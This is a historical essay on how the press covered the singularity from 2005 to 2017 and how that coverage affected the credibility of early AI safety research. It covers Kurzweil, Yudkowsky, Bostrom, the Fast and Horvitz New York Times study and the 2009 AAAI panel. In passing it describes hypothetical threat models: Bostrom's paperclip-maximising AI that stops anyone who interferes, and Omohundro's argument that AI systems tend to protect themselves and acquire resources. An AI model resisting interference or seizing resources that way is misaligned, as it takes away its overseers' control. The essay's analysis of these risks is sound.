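# Press coverage of the singularity and the credibility of early AI safety research, 2005 to 2017

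## What did "the singularity" mean, and who was warning about AI in 2005?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change, usually driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast or too deep to foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in 2005 with a book that predicted the singularity for 2045. Over the next twelve years, journalists often reported Kurzweil's forecasts together with a different concern, that people might lose control of powerful AI systems. A few researchers had already begun to work on that concern. Their field is now called AI safety research, and its goal is to make AI systems, especially future and more capable ones, do what people intend and stay under human control. These researchers needed machine learning researchers, the scientists who build programs that learn from data, to listen to them. It is not obvious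 whether the field's association with the singularity made that more or less likely.

### Three ideas under one word

I. J. Good, a British statistician, described an "intelligence explosion" forty years before Kurzweil's book. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and people would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

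Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But by 1970 he wanted an association to study safeguards, and he doubted that an off switch would be enough, since a clever machine could recommend who should operate it and later replace those people with robots. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran one of the early safety organisations, collected these passages in a timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, which he posted as lukeprog (2012).

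Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, built on Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, through AI, computer networks, links between brains and computers, or biology. He called this event a singularity because predictions would break down there, and described it as "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge expected it between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved steadily, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. He also thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool.

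In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued for a thesis of accelerating change. He held that technology improves exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, while most people expect it to add a constant amount. He estimated from his models that the rate of technical innovation was doubling every decade. Ten years at twice the pace of the year 2000, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to his figure of roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 pace in a single century. He extrapolated from such trends to predict that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell a machine's conversation from a person's, and that the singularity would follow in 2045.

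Kurzweil reached the second date by projecting the growth of computing hardware. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil put the capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, so each year's new machines would roughly equal all human brains together. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶, and a year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil took that as the mark of the singularity. AI Impacts found it unclear why a billion was the right multiple, or why matching humanity a decade earlier would not be disruptive enough. Kurzweil's case for the software was weaker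 still. He expected it to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and he assumed that understanding of the brain was also growing exponentially.

Good's argument would still apply if these curves were wrong. The step from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ is thirty doublings, which Kurzweil fitted into about fifteen years. If each doubling took two years, the step would take sixty years and his threshold would slip to the 2090s. If chip makers could no longer improve their chips after 2035, it might never come. But a programmer in 2095 with ordinary hardware could still find a method that makes a program slightly better than its makers at designing AI programs. Good's loop can start there, because it requires a capable enough designer and does not depend on the price of chips. Good's condition about control would also apply, and the makers would need a way to meet it in 2095 just as they would have in 2029.

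Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also didn't depend on his forecasts of when it would happen. According to Muehlhauser (2016), a history of AI predictions written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Good guessed 1978, then some time before 2000, then 1994 give or take ten years. All those dates had passed by the time Kurzweil's book came out.

Good's argument has weaknesses too. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and then the loop would slow down. Dates also matter to anyone deciding what to work on, since a reader who expects such machines in 2200 can accept every step of Good's reasoning and still see no reason to fund safety research this year.

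The three ideas were hard to keep apart in print. Vinge quoted Good at length, and Kurzweil quoted both. Kurzweil's account of the 2040s includes Good's explosion as one stage, in which machines redesign themselves in a faster and faster cycle. But when Kurzweil quoted Good's famous passage, he stopped at the last invention "man need ever make" and left out the condition about control.

### Who was giving the warnings

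Two small organisations did most of the early work. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's survival, including AI. Neither man was a machine learning researcher, and both had come from a set of internet mailing lists where futurists had argued about superhuman machines since the early 1990s.

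Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe the Singularity Institute's original mission as building safe advanced AI, for the sake of the enormous good such a system could do. Yudkowsky thought the first AI able to improve itself might gain almost unlimited physical power, so the outcome would depend on whether it was "Friendly", his term for an AI that acts for humanity's benefit. The institute later gave up trying to build advanced AI or hasten it and turned to the dangers, though Burden et al. could not establish exactly when.

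The change was complete by 2010, when Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues published a short statement of aims, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the institute did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur and wanted to make its consequences good. They suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and would not "fall to Moore's Law", the regular shrinking of transistors that had made computers cheaper for decades. They also admitted that diminishing returns might slow an explosion down. On all three points they differed from Kurzweil. Yet the institute still had the singularity in its name, and so did the Singularity Summit, the public conference it ran from 2006 to 2012, where its staff also met investors. The Summit included research as well as futurism. At the 2007 meeting in San Francisco, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro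 presented a paper on the nature of self-improving AI. This line of work led to his argument that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.

Outside this circle, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, suggested in *Wired* in 2000 that governments should restrict such technologies worldwide. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote a book on threats to civilisation, *Our Final Century*, but dismissed the singularity. As Burden et al. recount, he placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of "the visionary fringe", or beyond it, and compared their belief to the Rapture, when some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven.

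### Kurzweil's optimism and the safety researchers' concern

Kurzweil gave a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* to the perils of new technology, and he thought engineered viruses were already an existential threat. But he did not worry much about AI in particular. In the questions and answers he published with the book, the questioner asks what will protect people against a "pathological AI", and Kurzweil replies that it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI". Asked what happens if that one is unfriendly too, he answers that history favours the more intelligent civilisation, and refers the reader to his book for a strategy.

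That follows from what he thought the machines would be, even if it sounds glib. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their technology, through implants and microscopic robots in the brain, until the distinction disappeared. "Future machines will be human, even if they are not biological," he wrote in the book. If people themselves become the superintelligence of 2045, there is little reason to ask whether it will be on their side.

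Yudkowsky and Bostrom pictured a separate system pursuing whatever goal its designers managed to give it. Bostrom's example was a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It concludes that it could make more by turning the Earth into a paperclip factory, and that it should stop anyone who tries to interfere. The danger comes from the goal its designers gave it, not from malice or faulty reasoning. On this view, greater intelligence makes the danger worse, and a second, more intelligent machine is no protection unless someone has already solved the problem of its goals. Yudkowsky and Bostrom therefore disagreed with Kurzweil far more about what kind of thing a superintelligence would be than about when it would arrive.

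In September 2007, Yudkowsky tried to separate the ideas in an essay for the blog of the Singularity Institute, which was renamed MIRI in 2013 (MIRI, 2007). He described three schools, "Accelerating Change", "Event Horizon" and "Intelligence Explosion", named Kurzweil, Vinge and Good as their respective advocates, and sided with Good. He argued that each school has a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support each other: change speeds up, smarter minds would make the future stranger, and intelligence can be used to improve intelligence. But the strong claims conflict. For example, extending Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the year 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can predict that period. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, in which progress would outpace the earlier trend.

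He complained that people mashed the three into "Singularity paste". He thought a fourth meaning was worse, which he said readers invented after seeing a blog post about a newspaper article. In this version, some crazy nerds believe that something huge is going to happen, and it is a religion for geeks. This is a caricature by an interested party, and it doesn't show how many readers or scientists came away with that impression. But it shows that one of the main people giving the warnings already saw second-hand press coverage as a problem in 2007.

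### Machine learning in 2005

Machine learning researchers in 2005 saw little value in any of the three schools. Most of them worked on narrow tasks such as filtering spam, reading handwriting or recognising speech, and they judged a method by its error rate on a shared set of data. They could not run any experiment that would test a claim about machines surpassing people at everything. Neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, were decades old, but the hardware to run them at a useful size only arrived around 2012. Even the successes that Kurzweil listed were narrow programs that routed telephone calls, checked electrocardiograms or landed aircraft.

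The field also had a history of disappointed expectations. In 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A year earlier, an advisory committee had found that no computer could translate general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In Britain, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led the government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. Funding returned in the early 1980s for programs that imitated a human expert's decisions in one small area, but at a panel in 1984 senior researchers warned of an "AI winter" if expectations ran too high again. One of them, Drew McDermott, had written in 1976 that AI had always been "on the border of respectability", and therefore on the border of "crackpottery".

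Journalists had played a part in this. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The magazine also reported that a Stanford robot could roam the moon for months on its own, though it could barely get down a straight corridor. Muehlhauser, who recounts this, also found that the best-known early forecasts were often less extravagant in context than in later retellings. Still, he judged that the failure of the early hype "stuck with the field thereafter", and that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. He knew of no survey between 1972 and 2005 that asked experts when it would arrive. His evidence comes mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, so the mood of machine learning researchers in 2005 is partly an inference, but a fair one,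 since many senior people in the field had lived through at least one of the two busts.

Kurzweil's manner was unlikely to win over researchers who had watched their teachers' forecasts fail. He attributed working scientists' caution to "scientist's pessimism", by which he meant that they were too immersed in present difficulties to see where exponential growth was heading. To these researchers, the field had learned its caution from those failed forecasts.

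### What counts as credibility

The singularity got plenty of public attention, but public attention is different from credibility. Safety research had credibility to the extent that AI researchers thought it worth hearing, funding, publishing or joining. Nobody can observe that directly, but there is indirect evidence when established researchers endorse the work under their own names, when reviewers at the field's conferences and journals accept papers on it, and when students and working scientists take jobs in it, sometimes for less money than they could earn elsewhere. Funding is also evidence, but a grant that AI researchers have reviewed is better evidence than a gift from an investor, who may have got the idea from a magazine article. Surveys come closest to a direct measure, but they cover only the people who reply, and a researcher can agree that the risk is real without ever having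 read a safety paper.

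## What did the press report about the singularity and the dangers of AI?

The two obvious sources for a journalist writing about the singularity were Kurzweil, who by 2011 gave about 60 public lectures a year, and the Singularity Summit, where he appeared alongside staff of the Singularity Institute. Several outlets covered the second Summit, held in San Francisco over a weekend in September 2007.

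### One weekend, several stories

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, gave its report on the Summit a mild headline, *Techies Ponder Computers Smarter Than Us* (2007). Other outlets reprint AP stories under their own headlines. China Daily then ran nearly the same text as *Fear the machine* (2007), and Fox News ran it as *Scientists Fear Day Computers Become Smarter Than Humans*.

The text was calmer than those last two headlines. The reporter opened with black holes, moved on to brain implants, and quoted Rodney Brooks, a robotics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on the blurring line between people and computers. The warning about AI came from Yudkowsky, whose greatest fear was that a brilliant inventor would create a self-improving but amoral AI that turns hostile. The article then turned to Kurzweil, whom it called "director of the Singularity Institute" and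 who was so confident in his predictions that he had set a date of 2029.

Kurzweil's book gives roughly 2029 as the date for the Turing test, not for the singularity. "Director" may have meant that Kurzweil sat on the institute's board, but most readers would think that he ran it and that 2029 was its official forecast. Yet the story ends with Yudkowsky declining to name a day and arguing that uncertainty about the timing was "no excuse for closing your eyes and refusing to think about it". The reporter included the safety argument but wrongly attributed Kurzweil's forecast to the institute.

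Ronald Bailey covered the same meeting for the libertarian magazine *Reason* in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). He began with the danger, asking whether a super-smart AI would keep people as pets or turn the whole Earth, "including the messy organic bits like us", into computing material. But he also gave a date for it, 2030 or 2050 at the latest, before explaining anything else. He then went through the three schools that Yudkowsky had described that month and placed Kurzweil in only one of them. A general reporter with enough space and some interest in the distinction could therefore get it right in 2007, but the wire story, which far more people were likely to see, lacked both.

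### The engineers' magazine

Of the outlets discussed here, *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional association for electrical and electronics engineers, was the one machine learning researchers were most likely to read at work. In June 2008 it published a special report on the singularity. The lead essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*, opens with the claim that people have always wanted to escape death and that "singularitarians" now hope to do so by uploading their minds to computers. It calls Kurzweil "the leading spokesman for the life-everlasting version". One sentence covers the danger, and it credits science-fiction writers with scenarios in which humankind becomes the prey. The essay does not mention the Singularity Institute, and nobody from the institute is listed among the contributors, who included Brooks, two neuroscientists who study consciousness, the economist Robin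 Hanson, the science writer John Horgan and Vinge, who had the last word.

The magazine's editors acknowledged versions of the singularity "that dispense with the life-everlasting stuff", complained that the debate had "too much fixation on death avoidance", and thought other science magazines had been credulous. But they chose to argue against immortality and Kurzweil's timetable, neither of which safety researchers needed for their case. The essay was more favorable to the claim they did need, that a machine could match the brain. It described the brain as a very powerful and very odd computer, and reported that most mathematical philosophers think a machine could re-create all its functions: "It's a matter of time." But it gave engineers no answer to Good's question about how to keep such a machine under control, and no reason to think that anyone sensible was asking it.

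Another article in the report, *Singular Simplicity* by the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), had the same target. Nordmann described the singularity as the logical conclusion of exponential technological growth, and called that story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". Defining the singularity as accelerating change is fair to Kurzweil, but Nordmann's criticism barely addresses the intelligence explosion.

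The special report also included a guide to who was who in the singularity, which sorted people by how firmly they believed in it. It classed Bostrom as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years. In an online comment, Bostrom pointed out that the same guide had correctly quoted him as giving less than a 50% probability to superintelligence by 2033. Both could be true, because 30 years from 2008 is 2038, but odds below even do not suggest firm belief. The guide also said his central argument was that people would one day regret not having brought the singularity about sooner, a view Bostrom said he did not endorse. This is one person's complaint about one entry, though it is unusually easy to check. The guide's scale ran from belief to disbelief, which made it hard to place someone who thought superintelligence uncertain, possibly distant and worth preparing for.

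### From jellyfish to immortality

Forbes (2009) quoted Michael Vassar, the institute's president, as saying at the October 2009 Summit that humans after the singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world". This alarming comparison does not explain why the machines might do anything harmful or what anyone could do about it. According to Forbes, the crowd's favourite talk was about driverless cars ("Robots won't drink and drive"), and Kurzweil took the stage to wild applause. The article did quote the institute directly and report a range of opinion on timing, with some people not expecting the singularity for another 40 to 100 years.

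The *New York Times* ran a long feature on Kurzweil in its Sunday business section in June 2010. Horgan, who had debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit, called it "an enormous puff piece" in *Singularity Schtick*, published by Scientific American. By his account, the *Times* reported that Kurzweil intended to live for hundreds of years and resurrect his father, and that executives and investors were competing to pay as much as $25,000 for courses at Singularity University, a school Kurzweil had set up with help from Google's founders. The only sceptic Horgan found in the feature was a physicist who believed that innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure, and whom Horgan thought "as kooky as Kurzweil".

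Horgan's own objections were better. Kurzweil had argued that the brain's design must be simple enough to manage, because the compressed human genome takes up only about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists had spent two decades finding more complexity, and that ten years of genome research had produced few new treatments. This is a strong argument against expecting immortality. But Kurzweil's critics, like his admirers, had accepted his definition of the singularity. Horgan wrote that all predictions of it "entail superintelligence and immortality", which was not true of Good's prediction or Yudkowsky's argument.

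Some writers objected to treating the singularity as Kurzweil's idea. In August 2010, the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve wrote that the singularity "did not originate with Kurzweil", and traced the idea from Vinge's 1993 lecture to Yudkowsky. In December, IEET, a think tank sympathetic to using technology to enhance people, complained in *There's More to Singularity Studies Than Kurzweil* that he had acquired "unwarranted ownership" of the word, which it preferred to define as an intelligence explosion. The complaint is useful evidence because it came from people who liked the subject.

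Two months later Kurzweil's version reached the largest audience yet, when Time (2011) published a cover story by Lev Grossman headlined "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Grossman asked readers to suppress their "intellectual gag reflex" and treat the singularity as a serious hypothesis. He quoted Kurzweil throughout. He also quoted the biologists Aubrey de Grey, who wants to cure ageing, and Dennis Bray, who doubted that computers could match the complexity of living cells. Grossman noted that actual AI systems could usually do only one narrow thing, such as playing chess, but he quoted no machine learning researcher and no one from the Singularity Institute's staff.

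Grossman devotes six consecutive paragraphs to life extension. He mentions danger early on as the last item in a list of possibilities ("Maybe the computers will turn on humanity and annihilate us"), and later gives it four sentences. In them, Kurzweil admits that nobody can know what an advanced AI would choose to do, and Grossman mentions that one of the institute's goals is to make sure AI is friendly. Kurzweil then argues against banning the technology, and Grossman moves on. He does not explain what would make an AI unfriendly or what research might prevent it.

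He also quoted Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine but, like Kurzweil before him, left out the condition about control. This was the only place in the article where he could have given the safety argument in the words of a respected mathematician, and it would have taken one more line.

Grossman described the institute's relation to Kurzweil accurately but did little to clarify it. He wrote that singularitarians were not all "Kurzweilians, not by a long chalk". A few lines later he introduced the institute just after Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, and added that Kurzweil had co-founded the Summit too. He described the 2010 Summit, for which the institute had sent out the invitations, as a blend of "Davos and UFO convention", and accurately reported the presence of an expert on grey parrots, a professional magician and people handing out pamphlets about floating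 cities.

Other outlets then retold the story. Reason's *Time Magazine Stumbles Upon The Singularity* found the article "pretty respectful" and noted that it focused mostly on Kurzweil and de Grey. Time's cover had presented 2045 as the year of immortality. Within days, the summary under the headline of The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* warned that our species might become obsolete by that year, "overtaken by artificial intelligence". The date was still attributed to Kurzweil, although he had not predicted that machines would push people aside in 2045. The safety researchers had not given that date.

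### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

A handful of articles chosen because they discuss the singularity can show how the press mixed the singularity with the dangers of AI, but not how common such coverage was. The best source on how common it was is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), for which Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million in all. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000.

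Fast and Horvitz then paid online workers 15 cents for each paragraph they labeled, and had three workers label each one. The workers used five-point scales to rate how relevant the paragraph was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was. They also ticked boxes for particular hopes and concerns, including "loss of control". The researchers defined this as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, and gave Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example. They counted an article as expressing a concern if at least one of its paragraphs had that label.

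Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. The share of *Times* articles that mentioned AI fell to its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, with optimism and pessimism growing together. Fast and Horvitz did not know what caused the rise, but they noted that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page *Times* story in 2009 about a meeting of AI researchers that Horvitz had helped to lead. Singularity coverage is a poor explanation because Kurzweil's bestseller came out four years before the rise, and the *Times* feature and the *Time* cover came after it had begun.

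The percentage of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. The number of AI articles also rose, so a regular reader in 2015 would have met the idea far more than three times as often as in 1988. But the starting point was unusually low. The data begin just before an AI winter, and worry about AI's lack of progress peaked in 1988, so few readers then would have feared losing control of it.

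The reliability of the tripling depends largely on how many of the three workers had to tick a box before the label counted. To choose a rule, Fast and Horvitz checked by hand every paragraph that at least one worker had marked for one concern, military uses of AI. They calculated precision, the share of labelled paragraphs that express the concern, and recall, the share of paragraphs expressing the concern that the rule identifies.

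| Votes needed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Requiring votes from two of the three workers produced no false positives but missed 41% of the genuine cases. Requiring only one vote missed none, partly because the researchers never checked paragraphs that all three workers had passed over. They used one vote for every category because many of the hopes and concerns were rare. Loss of control, for example, had only 231 mentions in thirty years.

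If the rule worked exactly as well for loss of control as for military uses, about 187 of the 231 mentions would be genuine and 44 would be mistakes. A two-vote rule would have removed the mistakes but left only about 110 mentions, and a three-vote rule about 34, which is hardly enough to show a trend. The choice of one vote was therefore reasonable. However, military uses, such as robot soldiers, are probably easier to recognise. Workers could easily disagree about whether a paragraph on unsupervised trading software expresses a fear of losing control. Fast and Horvitz did not test precision for loss of control in the *Times*, and it may well be below 0.81.

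Errors of this sort could exaggerate the trend, hide part of it, or leave it unchanged. If one label in five was wrong in every period, the errors would cancel when the late figure is divided by the early one. If stray votes turned up in a constant share of articles, they would hide part of the increase. For example, a measured rise from 3% to 9% that includes one percentage point of noise at each end is really a fourfold rise, from 2% to 8%. But errors would exaggerate the trend if false labels became more common, which would have happened if the *Times* was writing longer pieces about AI by the 2010s. Three workers labeled each paragraph, so an article with one paragraph on AI had three chances of a wrong label, while an article with ten had thirty. Because there were so few mentions in the early years, a handful of errors either way would change the ratio. The increase is believable, but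 "more than triple" is best read as a rough estimate.

A rise in mentions also doesn't mean that danger dominated the coverage. The optimism rating is an average for the whole article, while a single paragraph is enough for the loss-of-control label. Grossman's cover story was not in the *Times* data, but under this method most of its paragraphs would have raised its optimism rating, and the one about an AI that might compete with us for resources would have put it in the loss-of-control count. A newspaper full of articles like that would show both a growing fear of losing control and an optimistic mood, which is what Fast and Horvitz found.

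Fast and Horvitz also gave the workers two categories for the singularity, a positive one for benefits such as immortality and a negative one for harms such as machines replacing or killing people. Comparing them could have shown which version of the singularity the *Times* reported more often, and whether the balance shifted after Kurzweil's book, but Fast and Horvitz don't discuss either category in their account of the trends. They do report that hopeful mentions of people merging with AI became more common. This is close to Kurzweil's vision, though the category also included robotic limbs for disabled people.

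Workers could also tick more than one box for the same article. A worker who read about Yudkowsky's fear of a hostile self-improving AI in a story on the Singularity Summit could reasonably tick both "singularity (negative)" and "loss of control". Some of the growth in the loss-of-control figure may therefore come from coverage of the singularity. Fast and Horvitz did not report how often workers applied both labels to the same article, which would be the most useful figure here. They also did not separate the years when Kurzweil was usually the subject's most prominent spokesman from 2014 and 2015, when more famous people took that role.

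They published a sample of the index terms that the *Times* attached to AI articles in each period. "Longevity" is on the list for 2000 to 2004 and "doomsday" is on the list for 2010 to 2015. The same two lists include "vacuum cleaners" and "e-learning," and a term needed to apply to only two AI articles to qualify, so the lists are weak evidence that coverage shifted from immortality to catastrophe.

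### Other studies of AI news

Later researchers did similar studies with other newspapers and methods. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews their results before adding its own study of coverage from 2022 and 2023. Most of the earlier studies agree with Fast and Horvitz that the tone was positive overall, though a few found it becoming slightly more negative over time. When journalists wrote about danger, the common subjects were bias and discrimination, job losses, loss of control, and catastrophes such as war or a singularity. They usually treated the singularity as a disaster rather than linking it to immortality, as Kurzweil did.

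The studies disagree about when the boom began. Fast and Horvitz saw a sharp rise from late 2009, but Ryazanov and colleagues report that several other studies put it between 2014 and 2016. Both could be right if the first rise was steep only compared with the quiet years before it. Brantner and Saurwein, who studied Austrian media from 1991 to 2018, found that about 40% of all mentions of AI came in the final year, so a doubling around 2010 would be barely visible on a graph of the whole period.

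There was not much AI news of any kind in the years when Kurzweil dominated the subject. Singularity stories may have done little harm or good because few people saw them. Their scarcity may also have made them more influential, since a magazine's only long article of the year about the future of AI has little competition in forming a reader's idea of who works on the subject. The article counts are not enough to tell which reading is right, because a cover story and a passing mention on page 30 each count as one article.

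In another study in the review, Brennen and colleagues examined whom journalists quote. In thirty years of American and British coverage, the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space given to such experts, and academics did worse than experts from industry. The same few names also recur in the magazine articles. The findings suggest that most machine learning researchers had little chance to correct the picture, because reporters never contacted them.

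The agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them drew on the same newspaper. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the *New York Times* was the dominant source in most of the largest studies, and that nearly all the research covered American or British outlets. The studies that read articles closely used between 40 and 136 of them, while the larger ones mostly counted words or topics. Word counts can show that "singularity" and "Kurzweil" appear in the same article as "danger", but not whether the journalist kept them apart, as Bailey did, or mixed them up, as the wire story did.

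All of this work measures text. Fast and Horvitz used the *Times* as a stand-in for public opinion and made some effort to test that choice. They trained a program on their labelled paragraphs to recognise concern about loss of control, then ran it on every post on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. The concern rose there as well, and in a check of 100 posts the program's precision was 0.8. That is decent evidence that concern rose together in the newspaper and among its wider public, though not about which influenced the other. AI researchers are a tiny part of both groups, and nobody in these studies asked them what they had read. Article counts therefore can't show whether a machine learning researcher who saw the Time cover forgot it or remembered it when a paper from the Singularity Institute arrived the following week.

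## How did the AI profession respond in 2008 and 2009?

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society of AI researchers, commissioned an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz, who later co-wrote the study of thirty years of *New York Times* coverage, chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University.

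The panel's written charge, which AAAI has kept on its website, included responding to concerns about the "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and addressing "the myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties about AI. The charge did not mention Kurzweil, but it cited Good on the intelligence explosion, Vinge on the singularity, films about machines that escape control, and Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that keep robots from harming people.

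The panel's 25 members were people whose opinions give a field credibility. They included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun, all well known for their work on machine learning or robotics. None came from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that no one from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that act morally, had been at the panel's meeting either. They had just published a book on that subject with Oxford University Press, so the panel's omissions can be explained without a link to Kurzweil. Two panel members, Grosz and Stone (2018), wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that Horvitz had intended "a largely field-internal reflection".

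The panel split into three subgroups. David McAllester, a machine learning theorist in Chicago, led the one on the pace of progress and fears about control. Milind Tambe's subgroup covered disruptive advances in the nearer term, and David Waltz's covered ethics and law. After several months of email and phone calls, most of the members met on February 21 and 22, 2009, at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safeguards for moving genes between organisms, and the chairs liked the connection. But they thought the situations were very different. The biologists had an urgent problem and had paused some experiments, while AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

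### The interim report

In August 2009 the chairs published a short summary, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), which they called an interim report. There was still no final report when the book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the summary in 2012, so it is the main record of what leading AI researchers thought. However, it is the chairs' summary, not a vote, and it includes no probabilities or counts of how many members held each view.

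The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, introduced the work of McAllester's subgroup as a review of "concerns expressed by lay people". They wrote that popular opinion expected either utopia or catastrophe. They pointed to "the writings of Ray Kurzweil and others" for the utopian view, and to novels and films in which people lose control of robots for the catastrophic one. Yudkowsky and Bostrom's argument about badly chosen goals fits neither description. The chairs said the panel had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but they did not say whose. The panel's charge mentions Good, but the only writers named in its report are Kurzweil and Asimov.

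The panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. These are separate claims, and a reason to doubt one may not apply to the others. For example, people could lose control of a system that never improves itself. The nearest thing to a reason in the report is the remark about disappointing progress. That is a fair argument against Kurzweil's dates, but it does little to weaken Good's argument, which did not depend on dates.

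McAllester's subgroup then suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted to turn attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

But the panel's members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". Verifying a system means showing in advance that it will stay within set limits across a whole range of situations, which gives more assurance than watching it behave well in a few tests. Such research resembled the work of AI safety researchers. Some panelists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and the forms it might take, and the chairs expected technical work to clarify how likely and how risky each form was.

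The panel's recommendations are hard to reconcile. If researchers still had to define an intelligence explosion before they could say how likely it was, the panel had a weak basis for assuring the public that it was unlikely. The advice makes more sense if the panel meant unlikely within the next few decades, but the chairs didn't specify a timeframe.

The panel was more willing to prepare for an unproven danger when it was of a familiar kind. The subgroup on shorter-term problems worried that criminals or hostile governments would build malware that could learn about its victims and secretly act against them. The chairs knew of no such case, yet they recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence" of the crime. The Singularity Institute applied the same kind of reasoning to superintelligence, but the panelists found malware easier to imagine.

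The rest of the report is about privacy, systems that can explain their reasoning, smooth handovers between automated and human control, legal liability when an autonomous system does harm, and machines that simulate feelings.

### A dissenter in the chair

McAllester, who led the subgroup on control, did not share the general scepticism. The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow described a conversation with him in a blog post, *The Singularity* (July 2009). McAllester expected two milestones. The first was "operational sentience", when people would be able to converse easily with computers. The second was the "AI chain reaction", when a computer would build a better version of itself and the process would repeat. He would not commit to a date, but he thought this could happen within a couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. Fortnow disagreed because he believed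 people think in ways computers never can.

The chain reaction is the same idea as Good's intelligence explosion. That November McAllester told a Pittsburgh newspaper that it would be "incredibly dangerous", and he put the chance of a singularity at 10% within 25 years and 90% within 75. Someone with those estimates could accept that the radical outcomes were unlikely over the next 25 years. But a 10% chance of something incredibly dangerous is a poor reason to reassure the public, as his own subgroup proposed to do.

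The chairs wrote only of "overall" scepticism, which is consistent with one panelist dissenting. Still, a reader of the report would not guess that McAllester, the nearest thing it had to an author on this subject, thought the singularity inevitable. Barbara Grosz, another panelist, later reported more disagreement. In slides for a 2015 talk, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, she included among the panel's findings that AI researchers disagreed about the potential for loss of control. Opinion in the field had started to change by then, which may have influenced her summary. McAllester remained interested in the subject and in 2024 was teaching it in his deep learning course (McAllester's *AI Safety* (2024)).

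### The front page

Panel members first presented their work in public on July 15, 2009, in a one-hour session at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*). Ten days later the *New York Times* published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) by its technology reporter John Markoff, which ran on the front page that Sunday. The story had a photograph of a robot that could plug itself in to recharge, with the caption "Servant now, master later?"

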